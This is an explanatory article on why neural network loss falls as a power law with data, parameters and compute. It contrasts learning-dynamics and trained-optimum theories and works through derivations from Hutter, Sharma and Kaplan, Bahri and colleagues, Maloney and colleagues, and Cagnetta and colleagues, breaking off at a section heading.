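# Why neural network loss falls as a power law: explanations from learning dynamics and from the trained optimum

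## What a scaling curve measures

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it: the number of training steps, the amount of data, the number of adjustable parameters, or the total computation. In many experiments, the error falls as a power law in the resource, down to some floor. Developers of large language models use these formulas to choose a model's size and training length before training begins. Researchers still disagree about why the power law appears. Some derive it from how the network changes during training, and others from the best result that training can reach. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers call several different curves "the scaling law".

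### Loss and gradient descent

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system: an architecture, which is a function with adjustable parameters θ; a dataset; an objective, or loss, which measures how well the function performs on the data; and a rule for updating the parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave it one tenth. A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, about 10.37, which *Practical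 Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) uses as the ceiling. Some developers report perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, which carries the same information. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a common yardstick for comparing AI developers.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

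θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The factor η is the learning rate. Most large runs change it during training, usually raising it briefly and then lowering it, according to a rule called the learning-rate schedule. Calculating the gradient on all the data would take too much compute, so the program estimates it from a batch, a small sample of examples.

When the learning rate changes, the number of steps is a poor measure of training progress, because a thousand steps at a tiny rate hardly move the parameters. Theorists therefore often use dynamic time, τ, which is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. A run of 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.002 and a run of 2,000 steps at 0.001 both reach τ = 2. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer network at many learning rates and plotted the loss against τ. With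 plain gradient descent on batches, the curves coincided. With Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each parameter's update, the curves coincided only for learning rates below the best one. The researchers suggest that larger rates add too much noise for the network to follow the gradient.

### Power laws and the irreducible loss

If a quantity y falls as a power of x, then y = A·x^(−p). Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − p·log x, which is a straight line with slope −p on logarithmic axes. The exponent p determines how much x must grow to reduce y by a given factor. Halving y takes four times as much x when p is 1/2, and eight times as much when p is 1/3.

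A language model's loss cannot follow a straight line on a log-log plot indefinitely. Most text could continue with several different words, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore defines a scaling law as a floor plus a power law, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C may be model size, data or compute. Only the reducible loss, L − L∞, gives a straight line on the log-log plot.

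Suppose the floor is 2 and four measurements, each with four times the resource of the one before, give losses of 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. Subtracting the floor leaves reducible losses of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which follow a power law with exponent 1/2. Without that subtraction, the fitted exponent is about 0.21 between the first two points and 0.08 between the last two. Researchers don't observe the floor directly in natural text, so they fit it together with the exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) wrote their laws for size, data and compute without a floor, which is one reason their exponents are smaller than later ones.

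The formula that most later work starts from comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study that introduced the model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the gap in loss between an ideal predictor and the best possible network with N parameters. B/D^β is the gap between that best network and the one training produces. As D grows without limit, B/D^β vanishes and the loss approaches E + A/N^α, the saturated loss of a model of that size.

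### Four curves with one name

The losses in this table are invented, with an irreducible loss of 2. All runs have the same batch size and a constant learning rate. In the first three rows, every batch is new. In the last three, a network so large that its size no longer affects the loss trains repeatedly on a fixed set of batches until its loss on held-out data stops falling.

| Parameters (millions) | Different batches | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps | At convergence |
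|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | unlimited | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 16 | unlimited | 3.625 | 2.825 | 2.425 | 2.225 | 2.125 | 2.025 |
| very large | 1,000 | – | – | – | – | – | 2.8 |
| very large | 16,000 | – | – | – | – | – | 2.1 |
| very large | 256,000 | – | – | – | – | – | 2.0125 |

*Loss along one run.* Reading the first row from left to right gives a training curve. The one-million-parameter model levels off at 2.4, and subtracting that from each loss leaves 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. These remainders halve with every fourfold increase in steps, so the dynamic exponent is 1/2. Subtracting the irreducible loss of 2 instead would leave 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which do not shrink by a constant factor. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) read real training curves this way, using the eight public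 language models of the Pythia suite. They measured each model at 13 points during training and fitted a separate saturated loss for each before comparing the declines.

*Final loss across datasets.* The last three entries of the right-hand column exceed the floor of 2 by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0125, so sixteen times the data divides the reducible loss by eight, which gives an exponent of 3/4. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) reports a curve of this type for networks that generate jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. It takes the lowest validation loss over many passes for each number of unique tokens, and its fit has an exponent of 0.74 above a floor of 7.195 nats. One dataset, of 6.4 million tokens, dominates that fit, so the evidence for the exponent is weak. The loss on that dataset reached its minimum after 6 of 196 scheduled passes, which is why such curves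 need the lowest loss of each run rather than the final loss.

*Saturated loss across model sizes.* In the first three entries of the same column, the reducible loss (the excess over 2) is 0.4, 0.1 and 0.025. It falls by a factor of four each time the number of parameters quadruples, so the exponent is 1. Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size is of this type, since it describes models trained to convergence on datasets large enough not to limit the loss.

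*The lower envelope at equal compute.* Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times examples processed, so at a fixed batch size it is roughly proportional to parameters times steps. Training one million parameters for 4,000 steps takes as much compute as training four million for 1,000, and the smaller model reaches the lower loss, 3.2 against 3.7. At 64 times that budget, the table has three models, with losses of 2.5, 2.3 and 2.425, and the middle-sized one has the lowest loss. The best reducible loss therefore falls from 1.2 to 0.3, a factor of 4, when compute grows by a factor of 64, which gives an exponent of 1/3.

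The envelope is shallower than either the training curve or the size curve because each increase in compute must be split between more parameters and more steps. In the additive formula, with compute proportional to N·D, the best split gives a compute exponent of αβ/(α + β). The first three rows of the table follow that formula with α = 1 and β = 1/2, which gives a compute exponent of 1/3. When both exponents are 1/3, as Liu and Gore propose for language models, the compute exponent is 1/6.

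The loss partway through a training run is higher than a shorter run would reach, because the learning rate is still high. For example, a run scheduled to last 130 billion tokens has a higher loss after 20 billion than a run planned to end at 20 billion. To build their envelope, Hoffmann and colleagues interpolated the training curves of models of many sizes and found the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. They trained each size with four schedule lengths, and every point on the envelope came from the last 15% of a run.

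Researchers also draw envelopes over other settings. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, take the lowest loss at each dataset size over all learning rates and batch sizes. They call the result "a different object from a single training curve" because any single run is optimal for only one data budget. The envelope's slope is the optimal data exponent.

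Some widely discussed plots show loss against release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models this way and finds that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Model size, data and training methods can all change from one release to the next, so the slope of such a plot is not a scaling exponent for any one of them.

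### Why steps and data are hard to tell apart

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) writes the number of examples a network processes as m = BS = nE, where B is batch size, S is the number of steps, n is dataset size, and E is the number of epochs, or passes over the data. In one-pass training E is 1, so n = BS, and doubling the steps at a fixed batch size doubles the data. The first three rows of the invented table would stay correct if its step columns were labeled "data" instead. Using dynamic time τ changes little here. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) notes that τ is also proportional to dataset size as long as the schedule keeps its shape.

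A power law measured in one-pass training doesn't show whether the network needed more updates or more data. The term B/D^β has the same ambiguity. Hoffmann and colleagues derive it by comparing the best network of size N with the network produced by a limited number of gradient steps on D tokens, each seen once. The gap between them reflects both too few steps and too little data, but the term represents both effects with D alone.

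Repeating data pulls them apart. Bryant and Liu use D for unique examples only and T for all examples seen, repeats included, and build the loss from three terms:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The first term accounts for the model being too small, the second for too little training, and the third for overfitting, in which a large network fits peculiarities of a small dataset. A further transformation of h keeps the predicted loss between the irreducible loss and the loss of an untrained model. With one epoch, T equals D, and when data are plentiful, the formula reduces to the additive one.

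Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that among models trained on the same total number of tokens, those with less unique data end with a higher loss. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each run on repeated data with two one-pass runs. The first used the same unique data but stopped after a single pass, so the difference in loss measures the effect of additional steps without new data. The second took the same number of steps as the repeated run but on fresh data, so the difference measures how much the lack of new data raised the loss.

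In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens were worth less in later epochs, by an amount that depended on the training budget. Averaged over eight epochs, they were worth nothing or less in runs with 5 training tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 of a fresh token in runs with 300. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a one-pass counterpart on the same data, the extra training raised the final loss.

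Liu and Gore argue that language model pretraining is limited mainly by the number of training steps and only secondarily by data. This fits the finding that a second pass over the same text helps almost as much as new text, since the second pass adds steps without adding data. Their view has a limit, though, because after enough repetition more steps cannot replace new text.

### Path or end point, data or network

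Explanations of these curves differ in two ways, the first of which is what they calculate. A learning-dynamics explanation uses the equations of gradient descent to derive the loss as a function of training time. A trained-optimum explanation derives the best loss that a given amount of data or a given model size allows, without modeling how training reaches it. Liu and colleagues call these the "dynamic" and "static" views.

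Theories also differ on where the power law comes from. In many, it comes from the data: the importance of the data's features falls off as a power of their rank, and the exponent of that decline determines the exponent of the loss. In others, the network and its loss function produce a power law even when the data contain none. Changing the corpus should change the exponent in the first kind of theory, but in the second it should mainly change the coefficient, the A or B in front of the power.

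A path theory and an end-point theory can both be right if they explain different terms of the loss. Liu and Gore combine both kinds of theory in one formula, where one term shrinks with dynamic time and others shrink with the width and depth of the network. The two kinds conflict over the term B/D^β, which is due to unfinished training in a path theory and to missing information in an end-point theory.

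Published explanations cover all four combinations. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) follow the path of training and derive the power law from the data, using a solvable linear model in which gradient descent learns strong features before weak ones. Sharma and Kaplan (2022) also start from the data but calculate the end point. If the data lie close to a surface with few dimensions, the number of dimensions determines how fast the best achievable loss falls. Liu and colleagues follow the path but attribute the power law to the network. They trace the slow decline to the way softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, interacts with cross-entropy when the correct prediction is nearly certain. Liu and Gore also attribute the power law to the network, but they explain the end point by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.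 The features interfere with one another, which leaves an error inversely proportional to the network's width after training has saturated.

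## Explanations from the best loss a trained model can reach

Even a fully trained network can learn only part of its task if its data or parameters are limited, and the reducible loss comes from the rest. Theorists derive a scaling law by working out how much the network learns and adding up the loss on what remains. The loss follows a power law if the remainder has a long tail, so that there is always more to learn but each further piece matters slightly less.

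### A learner that errs only on unseen items

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies nearly the simplest learner that behaves this way. Each example is an item from an infinite list, such as a word, paired with its own fixed label. The learner stores every example it sees, so it labels an item correctly if it has seen it before and makes an error if the item is new.

Let p_k be the probability of item k. The chance that D examples all miss item k is (1 − p_k)^D, and the chance that the next example is item k is p_k. Multiplying the two and summing over all items gives the expected error:

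E(D) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D

The shape of this curve depends entirely on the probabilities. Suppose they fall as a power of rank, p_k ∝ k^(−b), with b greater than 1 so that the sum is finite. Here b is the spectral exponent, the rate at which the strength of the data's features falls with rank, and an item's strength is its frequency. After D examples the learner has probably met every item with a probability well above 1/D and few of those well below it. The boundary lies where k^(−b) is about 1/D, which is at rank k* ≈ D^(1/b). The error is roughly the total probability of the items beyond that rank. Summing k^(−b) from k* onwards gives something proportional to k*^(−(b−1)), and therefore

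E(D) ∝ D^(−(b−1)/b)

With b = 2 the exponent is 1/2, so quadrupling the data doubles the rank the learner reaches and halves the probability of meeting something new. With b = 1.1 the exponent is only 1/11, or about 0.09. Hutter computed the exact expected error for these two cases, and power laws fitted to the curves had exponents close to the predicted ones except at very small D.

If the list is finite and all m items are equally likely, the error falls exponentially instead of as a power law. The sum reduces to (1 − 1/m)^D, which is close to e^(−D/m). With 1,000 items, the error is 37% after 1,000 examples, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. On logarithmic axes this curve keeps getting steeper, because there are no rarer items to slow the decline. An infinite list whose probabilities fall exponentially with rank gives a power law again, but with an exponent of 1.

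Measured exponents are usually well below 1. Hutter points out that once data are plentiful, the error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically falls as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1), depending on the loss function. He conjectures that any explanation of the smaller exponents needs data of unbounded complexity, which no finite model can fully capture.

He also tried the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book in the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of files for testing compression programs. An English word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so b is close to 1, where the predicted exponent reaches zero. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at moderate D. At larger D the true error fell faster than the fit, because the text has a limited number of different words and the error falls exponentially once the learner has seen nearly all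 of them.

Label noise adds an irreducible loss and, for squared error, a term proportional to 1/D from estimating each item's average label. The power law from unseen items remains, and it falls more slowly than 1/D.

The model's weakness is that it never generalizes from one item's label to another's. Hutter calls it "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" and leaves open whether the relation between b and the error exponent holds elsewhere. Data with structure shared across examples can produce a different curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's result with the Random Hierarchy Model, in which a layered grammar generates artificial data. A network's error on this data stays high until there are enough examples to infer the grammar's rules, then drops, giving an S-shaped curve. The drop comes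 at about v·m^L examples, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of rules for each symbol and L the number of layers. Experiments with deep convolutional networks confirmed this.

### Dividing up a data manifold

In most data, such as photographs, no two items are identical, so a network has to label a new one by its similarity to others. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derived a scaling law for model size from this similarity. They assume that a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold, a smooth surface with d dimensions, where d is much smaller than the number of pixels or tokens in the input. The network uses its parameters to divide the manifold into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each.

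In this argument, the network has to approximate a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube of side 1. Cutting the cube into smaller cubes of side s gives s^(−d) pieces. If each piece takes one parameter, the number of parameters is N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d). Suppose first that the approximation is constant within each piece. The function can change by an amount proportional to s across a piece, so the error is proportional to s. The loss is the squared error, so it is proportional to s² and falls as N^(−2/d).

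Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, do better than that, because they compute functions made of linear pieces. A straight line that matches a smooth curve at one point departs from it only through the curvature. The error within a piece is then proportional to s², the squared error to s⁴, and

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Cross-entropy gives the same exponent because, for small errors, its excess over the irreducible loss is proportional to the square of the error in the predicted probabilities.

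Halving the side s of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the loss falls more slowly with model size when d is high. When d = 8, each halving takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many parameters and reduces the loss by a factor of 16, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/2. Sharma and Kaplan also use this rapid growth in parameters to explain why scaling laws hold over such long ranges. Even if a few halvings of s take a network from its worst to its best performance, they cover a wide range of model sizes.

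The derivation of the exponent 4/d assumes that the target varies smoothly over the manifold, that there is enough data not to limit the loss, that training finds a good arrangement of the regions, and that the number of regions is proportional to N. A deep ReLU network can have far more linear pieces than parameters, but Sharma and Kaplan argue that it cannot adjust them independently. Even under these assumptions, the calculation gives only an upper bound on the loss, because a function with some special simplicity is easier to approximate. The predicted exponent is therefore at least about 4/d, with equality for a generic function.

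To test it, they controlled d by generating artificial data with a "teacher", a network with random weights and between 2 and 19 active inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate the teacher on an endless supply of fresh inputs. They then estimated d separately from 12,000 vectors of activity in each student's last hidden layer, using the distances from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. On a line, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first half the time, while in ten dimensions this happens about once in a thousand times. The measured dimension agreed closely with 4 divided by the measured scaling exponent.

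Two variations test the theory more strictly, because it made specific predictions for them. When the students trained on a loss proportional to the p-th power of the error, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as predicted. When the teacher was a sum of two functions, one of three inputs and one of six, the measured dimension was about the sum of the two functions' dimensions, but the exponent matched that of the six-input function alone. A network can learn the two functions in separate parts of itself, so only the harder one determines the exponent.

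The evidence from natural data is weaker. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs, matched the prediction well, although even the smallest overfitted somewhat. For language, Sharma and Kaplan used the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured, which implies a dimension of about 53. They measured a dimension of more than 90 in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. This satisfies the inequality, but the two figures are far from equal, and the method is unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates. Vectors from a single passage of text gave a dimension of about 7, so text may not have one well-defined dimension.

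The mismatch may be larger than it looked in 2020, since Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent without a loss floor. The exponent of 1/3 that Liu and Gore propose would imply only 12 dimensions. For language, then, the manifold argument gives a bound that is easily met and is little help in predicting the actual exponent.

### Four regimes for data and model size

Sharma and Kaplan considered only model size. With Bahri, Dyer and another colleague, they extended the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). The paper distinguishes four cases, depending on whether model size or the amount of data is growing and whether that quantity is already plentiful.

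| What grows | What stays fixed | What the loss approaches | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, already plentiful | A small model | The saturated loss of that model | 1 |
| Width, already large | A small dataset | The loss of an infinitely wide network on that dataset | 1 |
| Data | A model too large to limit the loss | The irreducible loss | Depends on the data |
| Parameters | A dataset too large to limit the loss | The irreducible loss | Depends on the data |

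Bahri and colleagues call the first two cases variance-limited. One is a small network trained on far more data than it has parameters. The average loss over its D training examples differs from the average over all possible data by a random amount, typically proportional to D^(−1/2), and this disturbs the trained weights by a similar amount. Disturbances in opposite directions cancel on average, leaving an effect on the loss proportional to their variance, which scales as 1/D. The same reasoning applies to width, the number of units in a layer. The predictions of a wide network fluctuate around those of an infinitely wide one with a variance proportional to 1/width, so the loss approaches its limit at that rate. In a deep network the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so the exponent is 1/2 in terms of parameters.

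The argument requires only a smooth limit, so the exponent should be the same for every task. To test how loss changes with dataset size, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on several image datasets and averaged over 20 random draws of each training set. To test how it changes with width, they trained networks between 64 and 11,585 units wide on 100 images and subtracted the loss of the infinitely wide limit. In both tests, the exponents were close to 1 across different architectures and loss functions. They trained these networks by gradient descent on the full dataset with a small learning rate. They expect the result to hold for small random batches too but do not prove it.

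An exponent of 1 describes only the final approach to a plateau. The networks developers build are closer to the other two cases, which Bahri and colleagues call resolution-limited. When D training points are scattered over a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest training point shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network fits every training point exactly, and both the network and the target change smoothly, its error at the new point is at most a constant times that distance. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d).

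The true rate is normally faster, because the loss is zero at each training point and its expansion there starts at second order or higher in the distance. If the network is an accurate piecewise linear approximation, the expansion starts at fourth order or higher, which gives the exponent 4/d again. The same argument applies to model size, with N as the number of points at which the network can match the target.

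In teacher–student experiments with 2 to 9 input dimensions, the exponents for data and model size both followed 4/d closely. On standard image datasets, the relation between exponent and measured dimension was much less clear. Merging the 100 image categories of CIFAR-100 into broader ones changed the loss but not the data exponent, while adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed the exponent strongly. This suggests that the exponent depends mostly on the inputs and little on the labels.

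### Why data and model size get the same exponent

The resolution-limited cases can be calculated exactly for linear models. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights. Very wide neural networks behave like linear models when the learning rate is small. The features are correlated, but they can be combined into uncorrelated ones and ranked by their variance across the data. The list of variances is called the spectrum. A kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing all their features, has the same spectrum.

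Suppose the variance of feature k is proportional to k^(−b). Each training example gives one equation for the unknown weights, so D examples can fix about D of them, mostly those of the strongest features. The loss is the variance that remains:

L(D) ∝ Σ k^(−b) over k > D, which is proportional to D^(−(b−1))

Bahri and colleagues first derive this for steep spectra, where the approximation is simple, and then use a method from statistical physics to extend it to any b greater than 1. A model with unlimited data but only N features misses the variance beyond about rank N, so its loss falls as N^(−(b−1)). In tests with random features of handwritten digits, the exponents for data and features followed the measured decay of the spectrum.

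The manifold argument can also be stated in terms of the kernel's spectrum. If a kernel on a d-dimensional manifold can be differentiated t times, its spectrum must fall at least as fast as k^(−(1+t/d)). A typical kernel's spectrum falls at this minimum rate, which gives the loss an exponent of t/d.

For the same b, Hutter's learner has a smaller exponent than the linear model: (b−1)/b, which at b = 2 is 1/2 compared with 1. Each of Hutter's examples contains a single item, usually a common one that the learner already knows, so from D examples it learns items only up to rank D^(1/b). In the linear model, every example contains a mixture of all the features, and each new example determines roughly one more weight. The exponent therefore depends on both the spectrum and how much can be learned from a single example.

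Data and model size are interchangeable in a linear model because training on D examples with N features amounts to solving D equations in N unknowns. The feature values form a table with a row for each example and a column for each feature. Too few rows and too few columns limit the solution in the same way, and when both are random samples, swapping them leaves the formula for the loss unchanged. Bahri and colleagues call this a duality and also found it with features from a trained image network, EfficientNet-B5. On CIFAR-10, the curve of loss against number of images coincided with the curve of loss against number of features.

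The derivation of the exponent b − 1 implicitly assumes that the target is a random combination weighting all features equally. The features' contributions to the target then fall with rank at the same rate as their variances, so the task exponent a, which measures how fast the contributions fall, equals b. Real labels need not satisfy this assumption. On CIFAR-10, Bahri and colleagues found that the loss fell more slowly as the dataset grew with the true labels than with artificial ones generated from the model's own features. The true labels weighted the features about equally only for the best-performing sets of features, including those a network had learned by training on the task.

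In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) calculated the loss when data and model size are both limited. In their model, a large number M of hidden features generates the data, and the kth feature has variance proportional to k^(−b). The learner sees N random mixtures of these features and fits D examples. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss is the product of two factors. The first is the variance left beyond rank N or D, whichever is smaller. The second is 1/(1 − r), where r is the smaller of N and D divided by the larger. This second factor is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and infinite when N equals D, because the model then uses enormous weights to fit chance patterns in its sample.

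Adding a penalty on large weights, called a ridge term, removes the infinity. When Maloney and colleagues tuned the penalty for each case, a simple formula fitted their simulations:

L(N, D) = L₀ (1/N + 1/D)^(b−1)

If D is much larger than N, the formula gives a loss that levels off at a value depending only on N. If N is much larger, that value depends only on D. Increasing only one of the two soon stops helping, and the best policy is to increase both in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues also found for language models. The formula differs from their additive one when both terms matter. With exponents of 1/3, equal coefficients and N = D, adding the separate losses gives 2·N^(−1/3), whereas this formula gives about 1.26·N^(−1/3).

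The solution also implies that the power law should end once N and D approach M, because no weaker features are left to learn. The loss then drops below the power law. Fitting such a break would reveal the size of the hidden feature space, but the published curves for language models in 2022 showed no sign of one.

Maloney and colleagues checked that natural data have the required spectrum. For CIFAR-10 images and for numerical representations of words in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the variances followed an approximate power law from about the tenth feature up to the number of input values or the number of examples, whichever was smaller. A linear transformation adds nothing to this spectrum, but passing the inputs through random ReLU units extended the power law to higher ranks, so a model can benefit from having more parameters than the input has values. Since random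 features are enough to extend the power law, the researchers think that learning good features is probably not essential to scaling laws, though it could still change the exponent.

### An exponent from the statistics of language

Language models do learn their features, and nobody can read off the spectrum that would determine their exponent. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by working with properties of the text itself. They propose that more data lets a model use more distant tokens. With little text, the model can learn only how a token depends on its nearest neighbors, because the influence of distant tokens is too weak to distinguish from chance.

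The derivation needs two measurable quantities. The first is the conditional entropy H_n, the lowest average loss possible for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. Extra context never makes prediction harder, so H_n falls toward a limit H_∞, the irreducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it falls as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The second quantity is the correlation between tokens n places apart. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, one counts how often the second follows the first at that distance and subtracts the frequency expected if the two were independent. The results form a large matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. The researchers assume that this strength falls as n^(−β). (This β is a property of the text and has nothing to do with the β in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.)

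In a training set of D tokens, random sampling gives each entry of the matrix an error proportional to D^(−1/2). A correlation is detectable only if it exceeds this noise, which requires n^(−β) to be larger than a constant times D^(−1/2). The amount of data needed to use a token at distance n is therefore proportional to n^(2β). Turned around, this gives the longest usable context for a given amount of data:

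n*(D) ∝ D^(1/(2β))

A model that uses this context perfectly and ignores everything beyond it has a loss of H at n = n*(D). Substituting n*(D) into the power law for the entropy gives the prediction:

L(D) − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Real models also have some excess loss because they use the context within reach imperfectly. Cagnetta and colleagues suppose that, at each fixed distance, this excess falls as D^(−δ) once the amount of data passes the threshold for that distance. Summing over all usable distances, they find that the total loss falls with the smaller of two exponents, δ and γ/(2β). The predicted exponent, γ/(2β), therefore holds only if δ is larger. They call this condition fast learning, meaning that the model has nearly finished learning from closer tokens by the time it has enough data to use a more distant one. They expect the condition to fail for shallow networks and for the fixed-feature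 models of the previous section, which do worse as the number of possible contexts grows.

The tests used WikiText and TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers measured β by counting alone. For TinyStories, they fitted the correlations at 15 distances between 1 and 200 tokens. The correlations in WikiText followed different power laws at short and long range, so they fitted only six distances up to 32 tokens, the range their training sets could make usable.

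The researchers estimated γ by training language models on more and more text and recording the loss separately for each context length. They could not estimate it by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The losses cannot fall below H_n, and at short lengths they stopped changing as the data grew, which suggests that they had nearly reached H_n. For TinyStories, the fit covers contexts of 1 to 16 tokens, and models with different architectures gave similar values. For WikiText, only the first three points had clearly converged, so that value of γ is weakly supported.

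To measure the scaling curve itself, they trained a new model for each dataset size. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes over the data, and checked that larger models did no better. They then took the lowest loss across several maximum context lengths. The curve's slope is what this report calls an optimal data exponent.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
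| Entropy decay γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation decay β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, five smallest datasets (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, widest range fitted (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sizes) |

On TinyStories, where β is 0.88, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the loss by about 20%. The predicted exponents agree with the observed ones, and no parameter in the predictions is fitted to the scaling curve. Neither the manifold theory nor the kernel theories have produced such a match for a language model. However, the agreement on TinyStories weakens as larger datasets are included in the fit. Cagnetta and colleagues expect some flattening when the usable context approaches the model's maximum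 context length.

A floor under the loss would also flatten the curve. The theory concerns the loss above H_∞, but the researchers fitted both γ and the observed exponent to the losses without subtracting H_∞. The comparison is still reasonable because, if the loss at D is close to the entropy at n*(D), the slopes of the two unsubtracted curves should also differ by a factor of 2β. But these slopes are not directly comparable to the exponent of one-third that some theories predict for the reducible loss.

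A second test looks at each context length separately. According to the theory, the loss at length n begins to level off when the amount of data reaches n^(2β), and its natural scale is n^(−γ). Dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should therefore make the curves for all context lengths collapse onto one. They did so on both datasets, and moving β outside its measured range made the collapse visibly worse.

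One exception was a LLaMA-style network trained on TinyStories, whose curves collapsed best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. With β = 0.65, the formula predicts a data exponent of 0.25, but the network's overall curve still agreed with 0.185. No single value of β accounts for both results, and Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

They tested the fast-learning assumption on contexts of up to 12 tokens, using only datasets at least ten times larger than the threshold for each length. With that much data, the model can already detect all the relevant correlations, so any further improvement must come from using them better. The loss at every length approached its limit with an exponent above 0.185, as the assumption requires. Each exponent depends on an estimate of that limit, which the researchers chose so that the points would lie as close as possible to a straight line. The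 evidence also comes from a single type of model on TinyStories.

In all these experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and nobody has shown that the same two power laws extend that far. The threshold for detecting pairs of tokens is also not an absolute limit on learning, since convolutional networks can learn some artificial hierarchical data from less text than this theory would allow. They can do this because they apply the same operation at every position.

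### The missing training run

None of these formulas contains a learning rate, a batch size or a number of steps. Hutter's learner learns an item after seeing it once. Sharma and Kaplan say that explaining how loss scales with compute would require dealing with optimization. Maloney and colleagues use the exact solution of the regression problem, which they describe as the limit of infinite training. They note that their model cannot capture scaling laws limited by compute. Cagnetta and colleagues did train their networks, but for many passes over the data (8 to 20 for the GPT-2-style models) and with settings tuned for each dataset.

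The theories therefore don't predict the loss partway through a run, or how a different optimizer would change the curve. In them, the optimizer affects the loss only if it fails to reach the optimum. This limits which models can be used to test them, because most large language models are trained on each token about once, and training stops while the loss is still falling. Chai and Xiong's models, for example, improved nearly as much from a second pass over the same text as from new text, so they had not reached their optimum after the first pass.

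In linear models, these explanations can partly account for training time. Bahri and colleagues note that the strength of the ridge penalty corresponds to the inverse of training time, so a stronger penalty acts much like stopping earlier. Choosing the best penalty is therefore like stopping at the best moment, although this still describes repeated training on a fixed dataset. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan analyze gradient descent itself in such a model, and recover the end-point exponents for data and model size by letting training time go to infinity.

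## How gradient descent turns many exponentials into a power law

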